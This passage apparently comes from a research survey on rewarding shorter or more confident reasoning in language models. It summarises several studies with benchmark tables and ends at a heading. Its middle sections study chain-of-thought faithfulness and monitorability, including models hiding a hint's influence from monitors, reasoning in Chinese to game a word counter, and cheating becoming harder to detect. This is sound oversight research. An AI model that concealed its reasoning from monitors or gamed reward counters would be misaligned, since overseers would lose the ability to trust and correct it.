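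Normalizing the correctness and confidence rewards separately can give a confident wrong response a higher advantage than a less confident right one. If half the responses in a group are right, the right ones have a correctness advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A wrong response whose certainty is two standard deviations above the mean then gets a combined advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces it. A right response whose certainty is one standard deviation below the mean gets 0.

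ConfClip, the confidence-weighted reward that Zhang and colleagues proposed, prevents confidence from outweighing correctness. It clips confidence to between 0.8 and 1, so every correct response earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one at most −0.8. Confidence can therefore change a reward by at most 0.2, while correctness changes it by at least 1.6.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH for one pass and tested them on several benchmarks:

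| Model | Reward | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | correctness | 63.1% | 78.4% | 1.8% | 39.4% |
| 3B | ConfClip | 64.3% | 79.2% | 5.2% | 39.8% |
| 7B | correctness | 71.5% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 50.3% |
| 7B | ConfClip | 72.4% | 85.2% | 6.5% | 50.2% |

The gains are small but appear on all three mathematics tests. Late in training, ConfClip produced shorter responses than plain GRPO, though the paper shows this only in a plot, without token counts. In Han and colleagues' experiments, adding a confidence term to the correctness reward also shortened responses, by about 9%, and raised accuracy slightly.

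The shortening probably comes from questions the model always gets right. On these questions, GRPO enlarges small differences in confidence, just as it does with length, so the model is rewarded for dropping hesitant passages. If it cuts too much and starts to fail, the group contains wrong responses again and correctness dominates the reward. This feedback, which is missing when confidence is the only reward, should make collapse less likely, but a single pass over MATH is too short to test that.

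### Confidence-adaptive thinking

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, use confidence to decide which comparisons a model should learn from. Their method, confidence-adaptive thinking, trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, instead of on rewards:

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 mathematics questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.
2. Pair up correct responses and prefer the shorter one. Pair up wrong responses and prefer the longer one.
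3. Score each pair. For correct responses, the score is the difference in $1/\text{length}$ times the difference in self-certainty, so it is highest when the preferred response is much shorter and also much more certain. For wrong responses, the sign of the certainty term is reversed, and the score is highest when the preferred response is longer and less certain.
4. Keep the best-scoring pairs, with at most one of each type per question.
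5. Train the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with weights that depend on self-certainty and length.

For example, suppose one correct response has 500 tokens and a self-certainty of 20, and another has 2,000 tokens and a self-certainty of 18. The score is $(1/500 - 1/2000) \times (20 - 18) = 0.003$. If the shorter response were less certain, the score would be negative and the pair would probably be dropped. The model therefore learns to be brief mainly from pairs in which the shorter response is also more certain.

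The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are below. ConCISE and DAST are earlier methods that also train on pairs. DAST estimates difficulty from how often the model answers a question correctly.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.7%, 3,657 | 53.3%, 12,831 | 49.2%, 8,553 |
| ConCISE | 89.5%, 2,187 | 48.9%, 8,854 | 50.2%, 6,030 |
| DAST | 93.5%, 2,997 | 56.7%, 10,804 | 52.0%, 8,068 |
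| CAT | 93.9%, 2,431 | 58.9%, 9,880 | 54.0%, 7,781 |
| CAT without confidence in the choice of pairs | 93.0%, 2,512 | 56.7%, 9,131 | 50.5%, 7,745 |
| CAT without the weights in step 5 | 93.6%, 2,869 | 53.3%, 10,859 | 51.5%, 7,877 |

CAT was more accurate than DAST and used fewer tokens on every benchmark, and this held for the two other models in the study. Many of the gaps are small. Each figure averages three runs, so on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, CAT's lead over DAST is two correct answers out of 90. ConCISE saved more tokens than CAT but lost accuracy on two of the three benchmarks.

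The last two rows suggest that confidence helps mostly with accuracy. Choosing pairs by confidence raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points and barely changed length on two of the benchmarks. The weights in step 5 saved more tokens, especially on MATH-500, but they depend on the response's length as well as its self-certainty, so the saving can't be attributed to confidence alone.

Jiang and colleagues describe the method as a move away from external supervision, but it still needs an answer key to tell correct pairs from wrong ones. It should be safer than a pure confidence reward because of this check and because training makes a single pass over responses from the original model. The model therefore can't generate new text, receive a higher confidence score for it and train on the result.

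### Training a model to predict its confidence

Training can also use confidence without rewarding it. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) began by interrupting 480 responses by the reasoning model Nemotron-Nano-8B to AIME 2024 questions before each "Wait" and having the model answer immediately. They measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities. After first reaching a confidence of 0.95, the model generated a median of 1,766 more tokens, and at high confidence the extra reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

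Stopping a response at that point is the obvious use, and an earlier method called DEER does so. Hosseini and colleagues instead fine-tune the model to state its confidence, then let it write normally. Their method, ConfSFT, uses 600 problems from past AIME contests:

1. The model answers the training questions as usual.
2. At selected points before a "Wait", it gives a trial answer, and the confidence in that answer becomes a label. A confidence of 0.83, for instance, becomes "84%", because labels go up in steps of two percentage points.
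3. Training appends a fixed phrase to the unfinished reasoning, "my confidence in the answer so far is", and teaches the model to continue with the label. The loss covers only the label's tokens, not the reasoning.
4. The updated model produces new responses and labels for the next round, for up to eight rounds.

Neither length nor correctness enters the loss, and the trained model doesn't mention its confidence when it answers questions. Its responses still got shorter. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with the average change in tokens:

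| Model | Before training | Stopping early (DEER) | Arora–Zanette penalty | ConfSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 48.7%, −49.8% | 63.3%, −5.5% | 65.2%, −11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 53.1%, −21.3% | 60.6%, −1.8% | 60.1%, −10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 49.8%, −55.0% | not tested | 69.5%, −19.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% | 69.9%, −2.5% | not tested | 70.8%, −11.1% |

Average accuracy stayed within about a point of the original, and Hosseini and colleagues found none of the changes statistically significant. Accuracy fell more on some individual benchmarks, such as 2.9 points for Gemma on AIME 2025 and 2.8 for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench. The reductions in length are modest compared with those from the better length penalties. The Arora–Zanette penalty shortened responses much more in its own paper's experiments than in this comparison, which may have used a mild version of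 it.

ConfSFT avoids the usual cause of collapse because it does not reward higher confidence. If the model's confidence is 40%, the loss is lowest when it predicts 40%, and a confident wrong answer has no advantage over a hesitant one. Training also never reinforces a particular chain of thought. The labels change with the model from round to round, but the loss does not reward the model for raising them.

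It is less clear why predicting confidence shortens responses. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognize when further reasoning has little value and acts on this without being told to. Training on randomly shuffled labels shortened responses less or not at all, so the effect depends on matching each label to the right point in the reasoning and isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning. The mix of activities in the reasoning, such as planning and checking, stayed about the same, which suggests that the model does a little less of each.

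## Tests of what else changes when responses get shorter

Developers also read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached a decision. Training could make this reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour without reducing accuracy. Researchers test for this by measuring faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects how the model actually decides. Monitorability is how well an observer can use the chain of thought to detect a specific property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint swayed the answer.

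Tests of faithfulness rely on behaviour because no one can observe the decision process directly. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) altered the reasoning, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If it stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on what it wrote. Other tests plant a hint in the question and check whether the model acknowledges using it. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) test whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

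### Faithfulness as prediction

In this test, a second language model sees a question and the answer that the model under test gave. It then predicts that model's answer to a similar question, once without the chain of thought and once with it. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the faithfulness score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

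Before any length training, Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is 9.5 of the 31.7 points available, which gives a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 29.8%.

The questions come from seven datasets. Six cover predictions about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and the seventh covers which group an autonomous vehicle should spare. Each related question is about a similar real case, such as a patient who differs only in genetic risk.

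Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using ThinkPrune's hard limit, Kimi k1.5's ranking of lengths within a group, and L1-Exact's target length. The table gives each model's faithfulness score, followed by its accuracy on MATH-500:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8%, 92% | 32.7%, 89% | 38.4%, 92% |
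| Hard limit | 29.6%, 91% | 29.0%, 93% | 38.5%, 93% |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty | 33.1%, 91% | 23.0%, 90% | 29.7%, 90% |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6%, 68% | 24.6%, 69% | 21.5%, 68% |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4%, 70% | 24.3%, 75% | 21.3%, 71% |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3%, 87% | 26.4%, 87% | 20.3%, 67% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The clearest exception is Qwen3-8B with the Kimi k1.5 penalty, where the reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The model's answers were as consistent as before, so the shorter reasoning itself was probably more informative. (The 95% intervals of the two scores overlap slightly.)

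The count of 11 depends heavily on one method. Nine of the 15 settings come from three L1 models, each tested with three target lengths. Faithfulness fell in eight of those nine settings and in three of the other six. The L1 models also lost up to 25 points on MATH-500, while the others lost at most 2, so some of the drop in faithfulness may reflect general damage to the L1 models instead of their shorter reasoning. With a target of 3,000 tokens, the L1 version of Qwen3-4B wrote nearly as much as the original on a general-knowledge test (2,032 tokens against 2,221), yet its faithfulness score was about 6 points lower.

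### Why the scores fell

A model that gives inconsistent answers is hard to predict no matter how good its explanations are. If it gives one answer to a question 60% of the time, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers per question and calculated the highest faithfulness score that any predictor could reach.

For Qwen3-4B with the Kimi k1.5 penalty, this ceiling fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model scored 51% of its ceiling. If the trained model had kept that proportion, it would have lost 7.6 points from inconsistency alone, about 80% of its actual loss. By the same calculation, inconsistency explains more than half the loss in eight of the 11 settings. It explains only about a quarter of the loss for the L1 version of Qwen3-4B at the two shorter targets, so the reasoning there seems to have become less informative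 as well.

Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). The first correlation is high partly because of the scoring method, in which inconsistency lowers the maximum faithfulness score.

Faithfulness fell most on the diabetes questions. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and for about 1% of the rest, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Elsewhere, training made answers more consistent. For example, L1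 training raised Qwen3-4B's faithfulness score on bank marketing questions by about 20 points.

Whether erratic answers count as unfaithful reasoning is debatable, because each chain of thought could accurately describe the decision that followed it and still be a poor guide to the next one. The distinction matters a great deal to an investigator studying one past decision, but little to a doctor who wants to know which features drive a model's diagnoses, since the explanation fails the doctor either way.

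The reasoning was least helpful on pairs of questions to which the model gave different answers. Even before training, it made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate on these pairs, whereas an ideal predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. In one case, Olmo3-7B's reasoning dismissed a patient's low genetic risk and treated glucose as decisive, but the model then gave a different answer for a patient who differed only in genetic risk. All three predictors correctly predicted the model's answer for the second patient without the reasoning, but not with it. In 10 of the 15 settings, training lowered accuracy on such pairs by a further 3 to 8 points.

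### Monitorability

To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues add a cue to a question and have another language model judge, from the chain of thought alone, whether the cue influenced the answer. The scoring method, which comes from Melody Guan and colleagues (2025), has to account for the possibility that a model might have given the cued answer even without the cue.

Suppose a model picks a certain answer 20% of the time without a cue and 60% of the time with one. The cue then accounts for at least two thirds of the cued answers. A monitor that flags half of those answers has a detection rate of 0.5 divided by two thirds, or 0.75 (the rate is capped at 1). The final score multiplies this rate by the geometric mean of two other rates: how often the monitor correctly does not flag a response when there is no cue, and how often it does not flag one when the cue is present but the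 model gives a different answer. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.69. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

One set of cues tests sycophancy, which is adjusting an answer to suit the user. For example, a model might get a question about tax credits along with messages from which it can infer the user's politics. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some wrote 70% less reasoning. Even the shortest chains of thought began with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views.

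The other cues are sentences added to 150 medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

Monitorability failed differently in the two models. At this target, Qwen3-8B often left the cue out of its reasoning. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the cue, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often presented the cue as agreeing with its own clinical conclusion. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%, and the scoring rules count them as failures to acknowledge the cue's influence.

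Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length. After hard-limit training with the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote more than Qwen3-8B but scored only 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. However, heavy compression is hard to separate from damage, because all three models also scored only 68% or 69% on MATH-500 at this target. The Kimi k1.5 penalty cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 84% without lowering its accuracy.

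A monitorability score can also stay stable while cues influence more answers, because it measures how detectable the influence is, not how common it is. After training with the Kimi k1.5 penalty, a cue about which diagnosis is most frequent raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the cued answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. A monitor that caught 80% of the swayed answers would then miss about 8 per 100 questions instead of 5. The sycophancy cues did not become noticeably more effective for any model.

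The study also has no model trained on correctness alone, so it can't separate the effect of length pressure from that of reinforcement learning in general. This matters because *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training with a correctness reward can itself raise monitorability. It also reports that allowing longer contexts in training may reduce this gain, even when it improves performance, so limiting length could sometimes help monitorability.

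Monitors that read only the chain of thought could also miss calculations that appear only in the final answer. Arora and Zanette gave their trained models a word problem about exchanging dollars for pounds and euros. The model trained with a penalty strength of 0.2 did the conversions in its reasoning. At 0.4, the model's reasoning only listed the steps to take, and every calculation appeared in the final answer.

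### Do models admit to using a hint?

Arora and Zanette also used hints to test faithfulness, and found that faithfulness fell as the length penalty got stronger. Researchers who repeated the test in 2026 found the opposite. They used Arora and Zanette's reward to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, and also tested the models Arora and Zanette had trained.

The test uses 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's reasoning uses the hint as evidence or justification, as judged by another language model. This rate rose roughly in line with how much training had shortened the model's responses to mathematics questions.

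The two results conflict mainly because they count different things. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". By that measure, a model that notes the professor's opinion, announces that it will think independently and then gives the professor's answer is faithful. By the newer measure, it is unfaithful. An invented set of 100 switched answers shows how one change in behaviour can move the measures in opposite directions:

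| What the model does with the hint in its reasoning | Original model | Model trained with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions it and relies on it | 30 | 40 |
| Mentions it but doesn't claim to rely on it | 30 | 5 |
| Never mentions it | 40 | 55 |
| **Faithfulness by keywords** | 60% | 45% |
| **Faithfulness by stated reliance** | 30% | 40% |

A length penalty could plausibly have this effect, because a passing mention of the hint that doesn't contribute to the answer is an obvious cut. In this example, the model more often states that it relied on the hint, but it also more often uses the hint without mentioning it. After training, a monitor that needs only some trace of the hint would do worse, while a reader who takes the stated reasons at face value would be misled less often by a false claim that the answer didn't depend on the hint.

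Applying both measures to Arora and Zanette's models provides the best evidence that the definition matters. The keyword search gave results consistent with theirs for all but one of the models, while the share of answers with stated reliance rose as the penalty got stronger. But the definition doesn't fully explain the different figures, because the hint's position in the prompt also changed the rates considerably. The researchers matched the original results only after moving the hint.

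Other work is also cautious about keyword searches. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a language model as the judge because a model can mention a hint that doesn't influence its reasoning. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful even if the model never mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) classifies using a hint without mentioning it as a "completeness violation", one kind of unfaithfulness. Its arithmetic experiments separately measure how often the hinted value appears in the reasoning and how often the model follows a wrong hint.

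It is still unclear why stated reliance rose. Training might have shifted the model towards response lengths at which the original model already acknowledged hints more often. To test this, the researchers took the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness rate at each length and applied it to the trained model's mix of lengths. For the model trained with the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained. The rates may also differ because each covers only the questions on which that model switched its answer, and those questions may vary between models.

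A follow-up test partly addresses this. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input, phrasing the question both positively and negatively to offset bias towards "yes" or "no". Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, models trained with the penalty more often admitted using it. They also did so when shown the untrained model's reasoning instead of their own, so their own text doesn't fully account for the difference.

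These results are compatible with the lower faithfulness that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found, because a model can acknowledge every hint it uses and still answer questions about similar patients inconsistently. A difference in definitions doesn't explain the drop in monitorability on the medical questions, because the monitor there also looked for reliance rather than a mention. The penalties, cues and condition of the trained models all differed, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

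### Shortcuts

The same researchers looked for signs that shorter reasoning makes models less thorough. They gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, it answered correctly 94% of the time, usually by going through the text word by word. After 100 steps of training with a penalty strength of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its wrong responses, it considered whole paragraphs at once and found no errors.

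With 100 responses from each model, the 10-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All the responses concern a single text. The baseline is the model before any reinforcement learning, so training on mathematics could have contributed to the difference even without a penalty. Asking the trained model to work step by step brought back its original strategy, which suggests that training changed only its default strategy and left the ability intact.

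In a programming test, the model had to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. After training with a length penalty, it often made the change correctly but stopped copying the class partway through, leaving out methods that needed no edits. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully. The model was still doing the reasoning and skipping only the copying. But a language model that read the chain of thought could not detect when methods would be missing, so a monitor here would have had to check the output itself.

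Other changes were smaller. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, three models trained with the penalty gave blunt refusals more often and explained refusals less often, but the overall refusal rate changed only slightly. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge found similar rates of hallucination, confusion and inappropriate tone with and without the penalty.

### Warnings from simpler tasks

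Some experimental evidence supports the concern that length penalties harm oversight. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that such penalties would reduce monitorability, then confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning beyond a fixed length. They also cite a 2025 study in which MacDermott and colleagues found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. Some models in the 2025 study learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because the word counter registered fewer words. Someone who read only English would have found that reasoning harder to follow, regardless of its monitorability score.

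A toy task can show that a mechanism exists, because the experimenter controls what the model needs to write down, but not how often the mechanism operates in ordinary training. The larger experiments are less able to show that the mechanism exists. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters and trained them on mathematics, where a correct solution contains nothing that the model would benefit from hiding. A length penalty might have a different effect in a task that rewards cheating, since admitting to cheating uses tokens and makes the cheating easier to detect.

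Larger models might also be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would let them leave informative steps out of their responses with little loss of accuracy. The experiments don't cover agents that carry out long tasks, where an observer may need to spot a hidden objective among many actions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing this with SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that hides side tasks inside complex assignments, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the assignments reliably.

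The experiments with trained models also tested only length penalties. Rewards based on likelihood or confidence can change the reasoning more drastically. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs on proofs, for example, the chains of thought nearly disappeared, which would leave a monitor almost nothing to read.

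## What developers report about released models

Most of the training runs described so far use models with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers' technical reports show that some much larger models were also trained with length rewards. These reports are weaker evidence about what a length reward does, because developers preparing a release usually change the data, the algorithm and the reward together, and few train a second model that differs only in the reward.

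### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

DeepSeek released two related models in December 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the main model's reward for reasoning and agent tasks combined a check of the outcome, a length penalty and a term for keeping to one language. DeepSeek trained the experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. The table gives accuracy and average output tokens for both, along with DeepSeek's figures for two closed models (Codeforces scores are ratings):

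| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | GPT-5 (high effort) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16k | 96.0%, 23k | 94.6%, 13k | 95.0%, 15k |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19k | 99.2%, 27k | 88.3%, 16k | 97.5%, 16k |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2%, 18k | 94.4%, 25k | 89.2%, 20k | 93.3%, 15k |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27k | 84.5%, 45k | 76.0%, 31k | 83.3%, 18k |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3%, 16k | 88.7%, 27k | 84.5%, 13k | 90.7%, 13k |
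| Codeforces | 2386, 42k | 2701, 77k | 2537, 29k | 2708, 22k |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7k | 85.7%, 16k | 85.7%, 8k | 91.9%, 8k |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, 21k | 30.6%, 35k | 26.3%, 15k | 37.7%, 15k |

Speciale scored higher than V3.2 on all eight benchmarks, by 2.9 to 6.7 points where the score is a percentage. It also averaged about 34,000 tokens, compared with 21,000 for V3.2. DeepSeek set stricter token limits for V3.2 to reduce cost and waiting time. At launch, DeepSeek (2025) recommended V3.2 for everyday use and offered Speciale only through its API, without tool use.

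If the extra tokens caused the whole gain, each additional 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points. By the break-even rule, a penalty on every token would cancel that gain at a strength of 0.000003 to 0.000008. The starting value in Su and Cardie's method is more than a hundred times higher.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, because the training data also differed. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on a mixture of reasoning, agent and alignment data, and Speciale on reasoning data alone. Speciale's training also included the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier model for mathematical proofs. Every benchmark in the table tests reasoning or expert knowledge, so specialization could account for part of the gain. How much the penalty changed is also unknown. DeepSeek doesn't give the penalty's formula or strength for either model, and it describes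 the penalty as "reduced" in one passage and the length restriction as removed in another.

The strength of the penalty probably mattered, because DeepSeek's printed formula for the advantage subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, that division cancels the penalty strength in groups where every response is correct. DeepSeek's loss still divides by response length, so the length bias that Liu and colleagues describe remains.

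Although V3.2 was trained with a length penalty, it still often checked its own work redundantly on tool-use benchmarks and exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens, which lowered its scores. These benchmarks used tools and environments that weren't part of its reinforcement learning.

Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than V3.2 and uses fewer tokens on seven of the eight benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scores 12.6 points higher with about 30% fewer tokens, although the models use different tokenizers, so their token counts are not directly comparable. Differences between developers' models can therefore be much larger than the difference between DeepSeek's two settings.

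### Moonshot's delayed penalty and alternating budgets

Moonshot AI has changed its approach to response length over several generations of Kimi models. For *Kimi k1.5* (2025), it used a length penalty that ranks responses within their group. The penalty seemed to slow early training in preliminary experiments, so Moonshot trained without it at first and then applied it at constant strength.

Kimi k1.5's developers also ran a separate training phase to produce a short-response model. They started from a checkpoint with a good balance of accuracy and length, applied the length penalty and sharply lowered the maximum response length. On the hard questions of AIME 2024, the resulting model averaged 3,272 tokens and scored 60.8%, far below the long-response version's 77.5%.

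*Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write CUDA kernels (programs for graphics processors), reports worse problems with Kimi's penalty. In a trial run on the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill, the model stopped writing any chain of thought after 10 training steps, and its reward collapsed. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar collapse on logic puzzles when they applied the penalty from the start.

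By the time of *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes a model with about a trillion parameters, Moonshot was giving each question its own token budget. It had noticed a new problem it calls length-overfitting: models trained under rigid budgets kept their reasoning short even when a hard question needed more reasoning and the limit allowed it.

The remedy, called Toggle, switches between two phases every $m$ iterations:

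$$R(y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{correct}}(y)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\text{acc} < c \ \text{ or } \ |y| \le \text{budget}(x)\big] & \text{in the budget phase} \\ R_{\text{correct}}(y) & \text{in the standard phase} \end{cases}$$

Here acc is the model's current accuracy on the question and $c$ is a threshold. Moonshot sets the budget at the start of training to a chosen percentile of the lengths of the correct responses, and then keeps it fixed.

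Suppose the threshold is 60%, a question's budget is 20,000 tokens, and the model writes a correct response of 30,000 tokens. If the model solves the question 75% of the time, the response earns 0 in the budget phase and 1 in the standard phase. If the model solves the question 50% of the time, the response earns 1 in both.

This design avoids several known causes of collapse. Like a hard limit, it gives wrong responses no reward at any length and stops rewarding brevity once every correct response fits the budget. The budget is also fixed, so it doesn't tighten as responses get shorter.

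Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Output fell by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training on only mathematics and programming also shortened responses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. This test is better controlled than a comparison of two releases because the starting model is the same. A run with the same extra training but no budgets would strengthen it, because further reinforcement learning can itself change response length.

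The released K2.5 was more accurate than K2 Thinking on all seven benchmarks for which Moonshot gives token counts, and it used about 16% fewer tokens on average. K2.5 also had extensive additional training on text and images, so neither change can be attributed to Toggle alone.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) offers some independent support for switching a penalty on and off. It trains a model to judge program code, with a length penalty inspired by Kimi's. The penalty applies only to long responses that earn a reward of at least 0.9, and only when at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward. Applying the penalty in phases shortened responses and avoided a late decline in reward that occurred without it. In a comparison run with a continuous penalty, median length fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, but the model took fewer investigative steps (7 instead of 10) and its success rate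 fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

### Apriel-Reasoner

The best controlled comparison in a developer's report is in ServiceNow's *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026). ServiceNow took a public 15-billion-parameter model that had no previous reinforcement learning and trained it on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling. The company has documented the training recipe but hasn't released the trained model's weights.

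Its length penalty applies only near the maximum response length $L$, which was about 16,000 tokens in training. In a buffer zone of width $B$ below the maximum, the penalty rises steadily from 0 to 1:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{task}}(y) - w\cdot\frac{|y| - (L - B)}{B} \qquad \text{for } L - B < |y| \le L$$

For a correct response, the weight $w$ is the share of the group's responses that are correct. For a response that is wrong or reaches the limit unfinished, $w$ is 1. With a 4,000-token buffer, for example, a correct response of 14,000 tokens is halfway through the buffer. It earns 0.5 if every response in the group is correct, but 0.94 if only one in eight is.

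Pardinas and colleagues compared this with a fixed penalty, where $w$ is always 1. The two versions had the same starting model, data and training algorithm, and the tests allowed about 32,000 tokens:

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed penalty | Penalty scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16.6k | 71.7%, 11.1k | 78.3%, 11.3k |
| GPQA | 68.8%, 10.5k | 68.9%, 4.5k | 69.8%, 5.8k |
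| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3.5k | 75.6%, 1.5k | 77.3%, 1.9k |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 61.4%, 14.9k | 67.7%, 7.0k | 70.8%, 7.4k |

Scaling the penalty raised accuracy on all four benchmarks and increased token use by 2% to 29%. The 6.6-point gain on AIME is equivalent to about two of its 30 questions, so it may be due to the choice of questions, even though the averages cover two training runs and 20 responses per question. That is less likely for the 1.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions.

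The two penalties differ only in groups that contain both right and wrong responses. If every response is right, the scaled weight is 1, and if every response is wrong, both versions apply the full penalty. The benefit must therefore come from questions the model sometimes solves, where a fixed penalty can discourage a long but successful attempt.

A breakdown of the AIME results fits this explanation. On the problems that the fixed-penalty model solved least often, the scaled version wrote longer responses and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. On easier problems, its correct responses were shorter. However, Pardinas and colleagues sorted the problems by the fixed-penalty model's results, so the hardest group includes some problems on which that model was merely unlucky. The scaled version would tend to do better on these even if the penalties were equally good.

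It is less clear how much of the shortening either penalty caused, because every run used one. Responses on MMLU-Pro averaged 3,500 tokens before training. Unless the buffer covers most of the 16,000-token range, the penalty would rarely have applied to responses that short, and the drop to 1,900 would have to come from training on problems with longer responses or from reinforcement learning in general. On AIME, the scaled version took about as many reasoning steps as the original model, but used about 35% fewer tokens per step in correct responses.

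### Effort settings and token counts

Developers also let users choose how much a model reasons, so that everyone isn't held to the same balance between accuracy and response length. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model that can switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. Its developers trained it to do this by fine-tuning it on paired responses with and without thinking, then applying reinforcement learning. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI announced a model that used maximum effort by default at launch, and said low and high settings would follow.

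Published comparisons often test models at the upper end of these scales. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at "high" and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Results at these settings don't show how many tokens the models use at lower ones.

Token counts can also depend on which developer reports them. DeepSeek and Moonshot list identical accuracies for Kimi K2 Thinking on seven benchmarks, but different lengths on most of them. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek reports 24,000 tokens and Moonshot reports 30,000. K2.5 uses 25,000 tokens, which is fewer than its predecessor by Moonshot's count but slightly more by DeepSeek's. The gap between the two counts is about as large as the reduction Moonshot reports for Toggle.

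Comparisons are safer when a single group tests the models under the same conditions. Pardinas and colleagues reran three other models of similar size on AIME 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade scored 76.0% with 19,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B scored 68.0% with 16,900, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored 57.3% with 12,500.

These figures are not enough to identify the reward used in training. A model may write less because of a length penalty, because it imitated shorter examples, or because it solves problems in fewer steps. For example, AI Beat (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code uses roughly 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6 and scores higher on several benchmarks, which is consistent with all three explanations.

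### Perplexity and confidence rewards in released models

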